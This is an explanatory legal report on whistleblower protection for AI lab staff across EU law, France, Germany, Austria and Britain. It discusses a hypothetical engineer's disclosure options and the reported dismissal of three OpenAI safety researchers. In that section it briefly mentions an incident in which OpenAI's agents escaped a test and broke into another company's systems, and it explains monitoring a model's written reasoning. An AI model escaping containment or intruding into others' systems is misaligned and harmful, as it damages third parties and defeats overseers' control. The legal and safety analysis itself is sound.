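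Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) assessed seven companies. None scored any points for promising feedback within three months or for giving a formal right to appeal the outcome of an investigation, and only one scored any for having independent, expert and well-resourced investigators. A zero may partly reflect what a company had not published, and a lab could have a separate policy for its European staff. But any company in the EU with 50 or more workers must by law give feedback within three months, so a policy without that deadline would not be enough for a large Paris office.

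A company with a good whistleblower policy may also still behave badly. Meta's code of conduct refers to its whistleblower policy, and the company runs an integrity line. But according to Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), Meta obtained an order to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from disparaging the company. A British member of parliament said that she faced a fine of $50,000 for each breach. Meta replied that she had signed the non-disparagement agreement voluntarily.

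## Sharing information with outside evaluators and advisers

Before going to a regulator or a newspaper, an employee may want to ask someone outside the company whether the problem is as serious as it looks. The Paris engineer might show the test score to a university biologist, a researcher at an evaluation group such as METR, a campaign group or a union official. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive does not specifically provide for such consultations.

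### The gap between the three routes

A private message to an evaluator is neither an internal report, because it leaves the company, nor an external report, because the evaluator is not a competent authority. Whether it counts as public disclosure is less clear. One confidential message does not put information in the public domain, but Recital 45 lists disclosure to civil society organisations, trade unions or the media as examples of public disclosure.

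The engineer would gain little by winning this argument, because the directive protects the message only if it was a public disclosure that met the strict conditions in Article 15. An engineer who privately consults one expert can therefore have less protection than one who reports to an authority, waits three months without result and then tells a newspaper.

This result is defensible because authorities must follow up reports and protect the reporter's identity, whereas a private group has no such duties under the directive and usually cannot order a lab to do anything. Still, an engineer may need an expert's help to interpret a biological test score and decide whether there is anything to report.

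### Rules that may still cover a private disclosure

An employee's simplest defence is that the conversation was part of the job. Under the Trade Secrets Directive, a disclosure is unlawful only if the company has not consented to it. A lab that appoints an employee to brief an evaluator consents to the employee sharing what the briefing requires. That consent may not cover other projects, other people at the evaluation group or the use of a private messaging app. Written instructions are the best evidence of what the lab allowed, but managers' past tolerance of similar conversations can also help.

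The engineer can also ask a question that reveals no secret. For example, a biologist can explain what a given score on a type of test would mean without knowing which lab ran it.

Disclosures to union officials are better protected than disclosures to most outsiders. The Trade Secrets Directive has an exception for disclosures to workers' representatives, and the Whistleblower Directive preserves national rules that protect workers who consult their representatives or unions. National law decides who counts as a representative, and a campaign group does not qualify just because some of its members are lab employees.

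A lawyer is usually the safest person to consult first. Lawyers owe their clients confidentiality, and legal privilege protects their communications with clients from disclosure. The engineer needs their own lawyer, since the lab's lawyers act for the lab. Privilege does not normally cover a campaigner who gives informal advice, and whether it covers an expert whom the lawyer consults depends on national law. Some countries also have public advice bodies, such as the Dutch Whistleblowers Authority, which advises people confidentially before they report.

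The Whistleblower Directive protects facilitators, who help someone make a report, but that protection does not expressly permit the engineer to give them trade secrets. It applies only to help given in a reporting process, so an evaluator who merely discusses the science is not a facilitator. French law is wider because it allows nonprofit organisations, as well as individuals, to be facilitators.

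Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights can protect a private disclosure that fits none of these rules. Under the six criteria used by the European Court of Human Rights, telling one discreet expert does less harm than publishing, and it may help show that the engineer checked the information carefully. The engineer would still have to explain why the lab's own experts could not have checked it.

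### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had helped to investigate the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems.

OpenAI said publicly that the three had mishandled sensitive information. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company described a pattern of misconduct with several policy violations but gave no specifics. It did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. On 9 October it said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

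Korbak, Wang and Balesni had published their side the day before in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. Their circumstances differ a good deal.

| | Relevant work | Reason the researcher reports being given | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
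| Korbak | Technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the Hugging Face incident | The way Korbak communicated with METR, stated orally and not in writing | Talking to METR was the job, and OpenAI was still developing its policies for such an investigation |
| Balesni | Work with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Board members and executives knew of the work, and Balesni consulted managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
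| Wang | Programme manager with access to an executive's email for recruiting | Accessing the executive's email | IT had failed to remove the access on request, and Wang reported opening one sensitive email by accident within minutes |

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by whistleblower advocates, is the source for Balesni's reason. "Monitorable" here means that people can detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. In the letter, the three also denied being the source for a September article in *The Information* about a supposedly less monitorable model design. They wrote that they had no reason to leak it because the article undermined their own work on limiting such designs.

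Later reports focused on private messages. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says the researchers were suspected of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

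Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because people also use them for ordinary privacy and the setting does not show what anyone wrote. However, the researchers will find it harder to prove that the messages were harmless once the messages are gone.

On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the US House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI about what they called the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. Constantin reports that they wanted answers by 13 November. According to a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), an earlier reply from OpenAI to Congress had cited research by METR and Redwood. OpenAI therefore did not treat Redwood as hostile, although citing its research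 is very different from letting staff send it model designs.

In their letter, the researchers mention rumours of another allegation, about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them. Koch and two co-authors see a contradiction in promising evaluators more access and then dismissing people for allegedly sharing information with evaluators. The two are consistent if the company permits some disclosures and punishes others. OpenAI has not explained what it had authorised, so it is unclear whether it did this.

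### How the same facts would fare in Paris

Suppose the three had worked for a lab's French subsidiary under French contracts, and everything else had happened as they and the company describe it.

The researchers would probably struggle to use the Whistleblower Directive. The burden of proof shifts to the employer only after an employee proves that they made a report or public disclosure and suffered a detriment. The researchers' letter describes no report of a breach to an authority or through an official internal channel, and a conversation with METR or Greenblatt doesn't count as either. Balesni's discussions with executives and board members come closest to an internal report, but they seem to have concerned future commitments on monitorability. A written warning that the lab was about to release a model whose safeguards no longer worked would support a much stronger claim. France also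 protects warnings about threats to the public interest, but this expands only what a report can cover, not who can receive it.

Korbak and Balesni say they were doing their jobs with the company's knowledge, and Wang's explanation concerns an accident with an email account, so their main defence is not really a whistleblower's defence.

Ordinary French employment law would help them more. An employer must invite the employee to a meeting before dismissal and then state its reasons in a letter, so an oral explanation like the one Korbak describes would not be enough. If the lab dismissed them without notice for serious misconduct, it would have to prove the misconduct, and the Labour Code gives the employee the benefit of any remaining doubt. The lab would need to specify what information they shared, who received it and which rule this broke, rather than just say that they had mishandled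 sensitive information.

Winning on this basis might not bring much money. For an employee with two years' service, French law normally caps compensation for unjustified dismissal at three and a half months' pay. The cap does not apply if the dismissal violated a fundamental freedom, including freedom of expression. The dismissal is then void, and the employee can seek reinstatement or at least six months' pay. If even one ground in the dismissal letter violates such a freedom, the whole dismissal can be void, even if the other grounds were valid. The researchers would therefore try to show that the lab had punished them partly for lawful discussion of safety, and would use the Strasbourg court's criteria to argue that the discussion deserved protection.

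Employees could also challenge the checks of their personal phones. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an employee whose employer had read his private messages on a work account, because the Romanian courts had not properly examined whether he had been warned and whether the monitoring was justified. Checking a personal phone is even more intrusive, although consent would matter. A French court could still admit evidence from the phone if it was indispensable to the lab's case and the intrusion was proportionate.

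If the lab also sued over trade secrets, it would have to prove that the messages contained one and that it had not consented to the disclosure. An unreleased model design would almost certainly qualify. The researchers could argue that they had authority to share it or, if not, that an exception applied. Telling an outside expert that a new design was hard to monitor would be easier to justify than sending the design itself.

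These facts would probably decide the dispute:

| Fact | Better for the researchers | Better for the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the messages | General discussion of safety, or public information | Unreleased model designs |
| Recipient | Had a confidentiality agreement covering the subject | Had no agreement with the lab |
| Company rules | Unsettled, or managers had allowed similar contacts | Clear, written and consistently enforced |
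| Earlier warnings | A dated report of a suspected breach | General concerns about the direction of research |
| Email access | Logs show one opening and a prompt report | Logs show repeated reading |

Based on the public accounts, Korbak would have the strongest answer if the exchanges with METR were the real reason for the dismissal, because the company had made Korbak the contact for METR. Balesni's case is harder to judge because it involved other AI companies, from which a lab has commercial reasons to keep secrets, and much would depend on what the executives had approved. Wang could have a good unfair-dismissal claim even without a whistleblower claim.

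### What agreements with embedded assessors change

Labs have controlled what outside evaluators publish. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. The companies that participated in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) decided which of their non-public information it could include.

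The newer agreements give some evaluators more independence. Under the arrangement it announced in October 2026, Anthropic cannot veto reports by METR's embedded team but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The dismissed researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR, but it did not.

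For staff, the main benefit is clearer consent. An engineer who answers an embedded assessor's question within the agreed scope is disclosing a trade secret with the company's permission, so the lab should have no trade-secret claim. The engineer should check that the assessor belongs to the embedded team, that the subject is within the scope and that the company allows the communication channel being used. An agreement with METR would not authorise a private conversation with a researcher at Redwood, and might not authorise one with a METR employee outside the embedded team. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would also protect the company.

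The power to redact lets a lab limit what the public learns, but it does not restrict what staff may tell the assessor. If the Paris engineer gave an assessor the test score and the lab removed it from the published report, the conversation would remain lawful. The redaction would not permit the engineer to publish the score separately, and it would help the lab show that it still treated the score as secret.

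A delay could matter more than a redaction if the danger is urgent. An assessor might finish a critical report a week before a release and then agree to hold the report for a month. OpenAI can only request a delay, but an assessor who depends on the company for access has a reason to agree. Telling an assessor is therefore no substitute for telling the AI Office. An assessor has no legal duty to reply within three months, and its silence does not entitle the engineer to go public.

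The assessors may have their own reporting rights. The Whistleblower Directive covers people who work for a company's contractors, and no agreement can waive its protection. Where the directive applies, an assessor who finds a suspected breach of the AI Act can report it to the AI Office even if the lab has redacted the same facts from the published report.

A lab could remove much of the uncertainty by making an assessor an official recipient of internal reports. The directive allows outside parties, such as the auditors mentioned in Recital 54, to run internal channels if they guarantee independence and confidentiality. A message to that assessor about a suspected breach could then count as an internal report, and the directive's deadlines and protection against dismissal would apply. Without such an appointment, an engineer who tells an assessor about a suspected breach should also report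 it through the official channel or to an authority on the same day.

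## Model weights and unpublished evaluation results

An employee who picks the right recipient can still lose protection by sending too much information. The Whistleblower Directive covers only information that the employee had reasonable grounds to consider necessary for revealing a breach. Under Article 10 of the Convention, a court weighs the value of the disclosure against all the harm it does. Disclosing model weights fails both tests in almost every case. Disclosing unpublished evaluation results often passes, depending on what the results show and how much of them the employee sends.

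### Why leaking weights is almost never necessary

Suppose the Paris engineer wants to prove that the released model can help a novice make a virus. The weights contain that ability, but inspecting them would not reveal it. A regulator would have to load them onto suitable hardware, test the model on biology and interpret its answers, whereas the lab's own score shows the problem immediately. If the breach is something else, such as a late incident report or a skipped test, the weights contain no evidence of it.

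The AI Office can also get information from the lab itself, because Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand the documentation that the lab must keep and any other information necessary to assess its compliance. A lab that gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer risks a fine. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this power as the foundation of the Act's enforcement.

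Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model itself or through independent experts. To check whether the lab complies with the Act, the office must first find that the information it got under Article 91 is insufficient. That condition does not apply when it is investigating a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the scientific panel. Mätzler notes that the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

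*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the European Commission adopted on 20 July, specifies the access the Commission can require, including access to the weights, the source code, and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. The Commission can require as much access as the lab's own employees have, which would include a helpful-only version if staff use one. It can also make the lab switch off logging so the lab cannot see which tests the officials run. Outside experts must keep business secrets confidential and maintain proper security.

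The engineer can therefore trigger an investigation without sending the weights. A useful report would include the model version, a description of what went wrong and when, and the location of the test record. A few lines from a log could show that the test took place.

Leaked weights also cause harm that leaked evaluation results do not. Once people have copied the weights, the lab cannot withdraw the copies or repair their safeguards. An engineer who posted a dangerous model's weights online to warn people would make the danger much worse. Models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, so a leak may also expose personal information about people unconnected to the lab. Since *Halet*, the Strasbourg court has counted harm to third parties and the public as well as to the employer.

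The same is true if the breach is bad security, for example if any employee can copy the lab's best model without leaving a trace. The engineer could prove this by copying the model, but a list of access permissions would prove it too.

### When the regulator cannot check a claim

The best argument for handing over weights is that the AI Office might have no other way to verify what the engineer says. Articles 91 and 92 give it no power to search a lab's offices, so it depends on what the lab supplies. If a lab had trained a dangerous model without notifying the Commission, it could respond to a request for access by denying that the model exists or by providing a weaker version under the same name. The threat of a fine is a weak deterrent if nobody can prove that the lab lied. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety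 teams inside the labs. This would make such concealment harder.

A cryptographic hash would solve much of the problem. It is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing a single number in the file produces a completely different code. The engineer could send the AI Office the hash of the weights, with the file's size and location, and nobody could run the model from that information. If the lab then supplied another version, the hashes would not match. The lab might have an innocent explanation, since labs update models often, but it would have to say what had happened to the original.

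A hash is of little use once the lab has deleted every copy of the model. The engineer could still send training records, test outputs or emails about the model, which would usually be enough to show that the lab should have notified the Commission. If there is initial evidence of a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety, the implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including a ban on releasing the model.

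A private transfer of the weights to the AI Office might therefore be necessary only if the lab were about to destroy the only copy, the other records proved too little, and the AI Office had a secure way to receive the file. The transfer would be hard to carry out, because the weights of a leading model can take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, and copying them would probably mean defeating security controls. Publishing the weights would still be unnecessary, since the Commission can appoint experts to repeat the test in confidence.

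If the AI Office has had the evidence for months and done nothing, the directive's rules on public disclosure may justify an engineer publishing the test results, but they do not justify publishing the weights. People can understand that a model failed a safety test without being able to run the model.

The argument also fails for a model outside the AI Act, such as one that only staff in San Francisco use. If the AI Office cannot demand access to the model because the Act does not apply, the lab has probably not breached the Act either. The engineer would then need to point to some other breach for the directive to cover the disclosure.

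### What makes a disclosure of results stronger or weaker

The AI Office's powers are a much weaker objection to disclosing evaluation results than to disclosing weights. Officials know a released model has weights, but they cannot ask for a particular test they have never heard of. If the lab left the biological test out of its documentation, a request under Article 91 would probably produce the same incomplete documents, so somebody has to tell the AI Office what is missing.

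A failed test that the lab has hidden from the AI Office is the easiest kind of result to justify reporting to the Office. The lab had to supply its evaluation results on request, so it has no good claim to keep them from the Office.

The engineer still has to decide how much to send. The name, date and location of the test may be enough, since the AI Office can then demand the record and compare the lab's answer with the report. Sending a copy of the results is easier to justify if someone might alter the original, or if a release is close. The Commission needs initial evidence of a breach before it can block a release, and it may not want to rely on one employee's word.

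Starting with a summary can also help protect the engineer's identity. If the Commission sends the lab preliminary findings in a case that could lead to a fine, the lab's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file without redactions. The implementing regulation treats people who voluntarily supplied a document as having agreed to this access. The lawyers and experts are not allowed to pass the documents on to the lab, and the Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases. But if a file's metadata contains the engineer's name, it is safer for the AI Office to get that file from the lab.

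The case for telling the public is stronger if the lab has made a false public claim about safety. Suppose it announced that its model gave novices no meaningful help with biological weapons, although the model had given such help in the lab's own test. Customers and governments may have relied on the announcement, and they would not learn from a confidential report that it was false. The engineer needs only the announcement, the score and a short explanation of the score to show the contradiction.

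Preliminary data is weaker evidence because labs test many unfinished versions of a model, and a bad score in March may be a poor guide to the version released in June. The engineer should find out whether the lab repeated the test, and make clear when reporting the score that it is preliminary.

Selective extracts can mislead the recipient and discredit the employee. If 11 of 12 test runs fell below the threshold, sending only the twelfth would give a false picture, and the lab would cite the omission as evidence of bad faith. A single page listing all 12 scores would be fairer and shorter than the full log of the most alarming run.

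The test questions, the model's answers and any wording that got past its filters are details that would help someone cause harm. An expert may need them to judge whether the test was sound, but newspaper readers do not. Publishing the questions can also spoil the test, because later models may learn the answers from the internet. The AI Office may have good reason to see this material, but the engineer should first ask whether the office wants it and how to send it securely.

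### Uncertain and disputed results

Test scores often depend on choices that have no single right answer. Martino Lena gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes refused dangerous tasks during tests of its abilities. OpenAI counted those refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the tasks if it had not refused. Counting refusals this way makes a lab less likely to overlook a dangerous ability but more likely to report one the model does not have.

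How a lab counts refusals can decide whether a model is judged to have crossed a danger threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60% on a 100-question test, and the model answers 54 questions correctly, gets 34 wrong and refuses 12. It scores 66% if refusals count as successes and 54% if they count as failures. Because the test is so small, each score also has a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points either way, so neither is clearly above or below the threshold.

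The engineer does not have to settle this argument before reporting. The Whistleblower Directive requires reasonable grounds for believing the information is true, and a score above the threshold under the lab's usual method should provide them. If the lab switched to the more favourable method after seeing the score, the switch is also worth reporting.

Article 10 of the Convention requires more checking, but not certainty. A rumour is not enough. In *Halet*, the European Court of Human Rights cited *Soares v. Portugal* (2016), where it had found no good faith because the applicant had no evidence for his allegations.

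Describing the dispute accurately is the engineer's best protection. The report should give the model version, the number of questions and how refusals were treated, and mention any serious disagreement among the staff. The statement "The model exceeded the threshold under our usual method, but the head of testing thinks the method overstates the risk" remains true whoever turns out to be right, while "The lab has released a biological weapon" could prove false.

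The duty to verify extends only as far as the circumstances permit. An engineer who cannot find the other test runs should not break into a restricted folder to get them. It is enough to tell the AI Office that they may exist and suggest that it ask for them.

Publishing an accusation against a named person requires particular care. In France, a man reported a former business partner's cosmetics to the authorities, then accused the partner in a LinkedIn article. An appeal court convicted him of defamation and imposed a suspended €10,000 fine. After a second appeal hearing, the Cour de cassation upheld the conviction in January 2026. It rejected his good-faith defence because he had not verified his claims and had wanted to harm the partner, according to a student case note, *L'auteur d'une diffamation peut-il bénéficier du statut protecteur de lanceur d'alerte ?* (Marivaux, 2026).

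The man had obtained his information outside a working relationship. The court said judges should apply the more protective *Halet* criteria to people who disclose confidential information from their work. A statement about the test ("the lab released the model after it failed") is much easier to defend than one about a manager ("she knowingly put lives at risk").

### Opening files and copying them

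Article 21(3) of the Whistleblower Directive protects employees from liability for obtaining the information they report, unless obtaining it was a "self-standing criminal offence". Under Recital 92, engineers who are allowed to open the results folder can copy the relevant files and take the copies home, even if their contracts say that the documents belong to the lab. The recital also grants immunity from civil and employment-law liability to people who look at files outside their normal work or at a colleague's emails. National criminal law governs liability for hacking and trespassing.

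The immunity covers only information that the employee reports, and only acts necessary to reveal the breach. An engineer who downloads 4,000 files and reports one could therefore be liable for taking the other 3,999. Employees who need to search a folder for evidence can reduce this risk by searching it at work and copying only what is relevant.

An employee who commits a crime to get information does not lose the protection for reporting it, because Recital 92 expressly preserves the defence in Article 21(7). If the engineer used a colleague's password, the state could prosecute that act, but the engineer could still defeat the lab's trade-secret claim if the report met the directive's conditions.

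The meaning of "self-standing" is less clear in a country where copying a trade secret without permission is a crime. The better reading is that the offence must involve something more than taking the employer's information, such as breaking into a computer or a building, because otherwise employees would lose immunity for the copying that Recital 92 describes. But a prosecutor could argue that the copying is a separate offence because it is complete before anyone reports anything, and an engineer cannot count on a national court to reject that argument.

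*Directive 2013/40/EU* sets a common minimum for the crime of hacking in the EU states it binds. Article 3 requires them to punish intentional access "without right" that infringes a security measure. An employee who opens a folder with their own login and permissions infringes no security measure, but one who uses a colleague's password probably does. States can exempt minor cases, such as those that cause little damage or risk, but a court would be very unlikely to treat access to the unpublished weights of a leading model as minor.

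### Criminal law in Germany, France and Austria

Section 23 of Germany's Trade Secrets Act, reproduced in Hefendehl (2024), *Wichtige Bestimmungen aus dem GeschGehG*, punishes unauthorised copying or disclosure with up to three years in prison or a fine. The person must have acted to promote someone's competitive position, out of self-interest, for a third party's benefit or to harm the company. An engineer who reports a danger to the AI Office for safety reasons should have none of these motives, but a prosecutor might argue that someone who gives a newspaper a story acts for the newspaper's benefit. However, section 23 punishes only acts that section 4 prohibits, and section 5 makes exceptions to that prohibition for free expression and revealing misconduct.

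Section 23 also treats current and former employees differently. The offence of disclosing a secret learned lawfully at work applies only during employment. An engineer who leaves the lab and later describes the test score from memory does not commit this offence, although the lab may still have a civil claim. Copying the file without permission before leaving could be a crime if the engineer had one of the listed motives.

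An investigation can harm an employee even if it leads to no charges. Investigators may be able to search the employee's home and seize devices. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) advises companies to consider criminal complaints under section 23 because the state has investigative tools unavailable in a civil case. It adds that criminal enforcement can strengthen a company's leverage and deter others.

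French law relies more on general computer offences. The Penal Code punishes fraudulent access to a computer system. It separately punishes fraudulently extracting or copying data from one, with a maximum of five years in prison. This second offence does not require a break-in, so having a valid login may not be a defence.

French whistleblowers have a defence in Article 122-9 of the Penal Code. Marivaux explains that it originally covered only the breach of a legally protected secret, and that parliament extended it in 2022 to taking, diverting or receiving documents connected with the disclosure. The whistleblower must have learned of the information lawfully. The defence therefore suits an engineer who copies a file they were already allowed to read.

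The remaining doubt is whether Article 122-9 covers the extraction of computer data, which it does not mention. In the cosmetics case, the Cour de cassation read the article literally and held that it did not apply to defamation, and a prosecutor could ask for an equally literal reading here. The engineer could reply that people now take documents by copying files, and that the 2022 amendment would achieve little if it covered only paper. The engineer's argument is more convincing, but a court could still reject it.

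The Austrian trade-secret offence is narrower. JUSLINE's *§ 11 UWG Verletzung von Geschäfts- oder Betriebsgeheimnissen* sets a maximum of one year in prison for employees who, while still working for the company, pass on business secrets without authority "for purposes of competition". A warning to a regulator has no such purpose, though showing the results to a rival lab in a job interview might.

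Halet's case also suggests that having a login may not protect an employee. The trial court in Luxembourg convicted him of fraudulent access to a data system. On appeal, the prosecutor asked the judges to find instead that he had "fraudulently remained" in it, wording that can cover someone who entered with permission and then misused their access.

For most employees, the safest course is to leave the files where they are and tell the AI Office where to find them. If the lab seems likely to delete the evidence, using normal access permissions to copy one relevant document is much easier to defend than copying a whole folder.

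### Five disclosures compared

The table shows whether each law would protect the Paris engineer, assuming that the engineer opened the file with permission, reasonably suspects that the lab breached its duty to reduce systemic risks, and has not yet reported the matter to anyone. Each answer has a certainty rating.

| Disclosure | Article 5 exceptions | Whistleblower Directive | Article 10 of the Convention |
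|---|---|---|---|
| Summary to the AI Office | **Probably.** It reveals apparent misconduct to a body that must keep it secret, but the engineer may have to prove the misconduct. Certainty: medium | **Yes.** The AI Office is a proper recipient, and the summary contains little beyond the suspected breach. Certainty: high | **Probably.** The danger is serious and the harm to the lab is small, but the engineer must explain why they did not go to the safety team first. Certainty: medium to high |
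| Full results to the AI Office | **Probably.** The same reasons apply, but unrelated secrets in the file are harder to justify. Certainty: medium | **Probably.** The results are direct evidence, but some pages may be superfluous. Certainty: medium to high | **Probably.** The recipient's duty of secrecy limits the harm. Certainty: medium |
| Results to a journalist, without the test questions | **Uncertain.** A court would have to balance free expression against the lab's interests. Certainty: low | **Doubtful.** No authority has had time to act, so the engineer must show an imminent or manifest danger, or a reason why an authority would not help. Certainty: medium | **Uncertain.** The public interest is strong, but the engineer tried no other route. Certainty: low |
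| Test prompts posted online | **Probably not.** The prompts reveal little misconduct and may help people misuse the model. Certainty: medium | **No, in most cases.** The public does not need them to understand the breach. Certainty: high | **Probably not.** The possible harm to the public outweighs their small value. Certainty: medium to high |
| Weights posted online | **No.** They are not needed to reveal misconduct, and no balancing is likely to favour their release. Certainty: very high | **No.** They fail the necessity test. Certainty: very high | **No.** The harm is irreversible and may affect anyone. Certainty: high |

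If the engineer sends the AI Office a summary, the weakness under Article 5 should rarely matter, because the engineer would need its exceptions only as a fallback.

An engineer cannot know exactly what an investigator will need, so it is hard to tell which pages of the full results are unnecessary. A court should therefore forgive a few extra pages of test data sent to a regulator that must keep them confidential. It would be less forgiving if the engineer attached the plans for the lab's next model.

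Legal protection for the disclosure to the journalist depends most on the facts. If the engineer had first reported to a national authority, and it had taken no appropriate action within the time allowed, the Whistleblower Directive would probably protect the publication. A false public statement by the lab would help the engineer under Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive and Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Evidence that senior managers had overruled the safety team when it raised the problem would also help.

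Disclosing test prompts is easier to defend if they show that the test was a sham. If the lab claimed to have tested rigorously for biological risks but had asked the model only ten questions from a school textbook, those questions would be the evidence, and publishing them would not help anyone make a weapon. The engineer would still have to meet the directive's conditions for going public, but would not lose the case just because disclosing the prompts was unnecessary or dangerous.

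A similar change of facts would not protect an engineer who published model weights. The engineer could have good grounds to reveal that the lab had hidden a failed test, lied to its customers and ignored its own safety team. If they also posted the weights, the lab could still dismiss and sue them for that. A court would have to keep the penalty proportionate under Article 10 of the Convention, but it would have little reason to treat the release of the weights as whistleblowing.

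## Staff in Britain, Switzerland and the United States

Unlike the Paris engineer, most employees of the leading labs work in the United States. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and several American labs have research offices in Zurich. The AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, even one with no staff there, but an employee's protection against dismissal depends mainly on where they work. A researcher in San Francisco who reports that a model on sale in France breaches the AI Act may therefore have no European right to keep their job, even if they were the only person who knew of the breach.

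### Britain's whistleblowing law

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added a chapter on whistleblowing to the Employment Rights Act 1996, which covers England, Wales and Scotland. The chapter protects workers who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a miscarriage of justice, danger to anyone's health or safety, environmental damage, or deliberate concealment of any of these.

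In Britain, a disclosure about danger to health or safety can qualify for protection even if nobody has broken a law. An engineer in London who found the biological test score would therefore not have to work out whether the lab had breached the AI Act. British law also does not have Ireland's exclusion for dangers that workers are employed to detect, so safety testers can rely on this protection too.

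The danger must be past, present or "likely". In *Kraus v Penson* (2003), an appeal tribunal decided that a "likely" breach of a legal obligation means a probable one, not a possible one. A lab could argue that an epidemic with a 1% chance of happening is not likely. The engineer could reply that the Act requires likely danger, not likely harm, and that a 1% chance of an epidemic is already a danger. The reply is convincing, but an engineer who reports a remote risk should explain why it is a danger now.

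Britain's whistleblowing law applies even if the failure happened abroad or broke only foreign law. A London engineer can therefore be protected for revealing a breach of the EU AI Act, even though Britain has no equivalent of that act.

If an employer dismisses a worker mainly for making a protected disclosure, the dismissal is automatically unfair, however short the worker's service. Compensation has no cap, and a worker who applies within seven days can ask for an order that continues their pay until the hearing. But workers with too little service to claim ordinary unfair dismissal generally have to prove the employer's reason themselves, whereas the Whistleblower Directive presumes retaliation.

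Section 43J voids any part of an agreement that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. The Google DeepMind staff in London who objected to limits on what they could say about AI can rely on this to disclose a specific danger, but not to criticize the company's strategy.

### Telling outsiders in Britain

Workers are safest telling their employer or their own lawyer. They can also go to a "prescribed person", usually a regulator that ministers have named for a particular subject, if they reasonably believe that their concern falls within that subject and that the information is substantially true.

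Grant Thornton's *Speaking up on the whistleblowing framework* points out that no prescribed person specifically covers the technology sector. The Information Commissioner covers data protection, and the Health and Safety Executive covers dangers to the public from people's work. Those dangers could arguably include a dangerous model, although the Executive's inspectors mostly deal with more ordinary workplaces. Ministers can add to the list of prescribed persons, as they did in 2026 with the Security Industry Authority, which regulates private security firms.

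The AI Office is an EU body and not a British prescribed person, so a report to it has to meet the tests for wider disclosure, as a disclosure to a newspaper would. Under section 43G, the engineer must reasonably believe the information to be substantially true, must not be seeking personal gain, and must act reasonably in all the circumstances. They must also meet one of these conditions:

- They have already told their employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing.
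- They reasonably believe that the employer will punish them if they tell the employer or a prescribed person.
- No prescribed person covers the subject, and they reasonably believe that telling the employer would probably lead to the concealment or destruction of evidence.

Section 43H drops these three conditions if the failure is "exceptionally serious", but does not define the phrase. A model that gives novices usable instructions for a pathogen should qualify.

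A tribunal has to consider who received the information and what the employer did about any earlier report. An engineer could fairly easily justify telling the AI Office in confidence after the safety team had ignored a warning. British law can also protect an engineer who goes to a newspaper after reporting only internally, whereas the Whistleblower Directive normally requires giving an authority three months to respond first. But the engineer cannot be sure in advance that a tribunal will find the disclosure reasonable.

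A disclosure gets no protection if making it is a crime, as it may be when the government has classified a test result. The National Security Act 2023 also makes it a crime, in some cases, to disclose trade secrets with the intention of benefiting a foreign power. A safety warning to an EU regulator does not obviously fall under that Act, but an engineer should take legal advice before sending technical files abroad.

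### Breach of confidence

British whistleblowing law mainly restricts what employers can do to workers. It has no equivalent of the Whistleblower Directive's immunity from lawsuits. A court is unlikely to punish a disclosure that the law protects, but if a lab sues an engineer for disclosing a trade secret, the engineer has to rely largely on defences that judges have developed.

Britain implemented the Trade Secrets Directive even though it had already given notice that it would leave the EU (Aplin and Arnold, 2019, *UK implementation of the Trade Secrets Directive*). Under *The Trade Secrets (Enforcement, etc.) Regulations 2018*, disclosing a trade secret is unlawful if it is a breach of confidence. The regulations do not list the exceptions in Article 5 of the directive. According to their explanatory note (reproduced by ICLR, a publisher of law reports), existing British law on breach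 of confidence already implemented that part of the directive.

Article 5 still has some influence because a court can grant wider remedies than the regulations provide only if those remedies respect the directive's safeguards, which include Article 5. A London engineer can therefore cite it, but the public-interest defence to breach of confidence will usually matter more.

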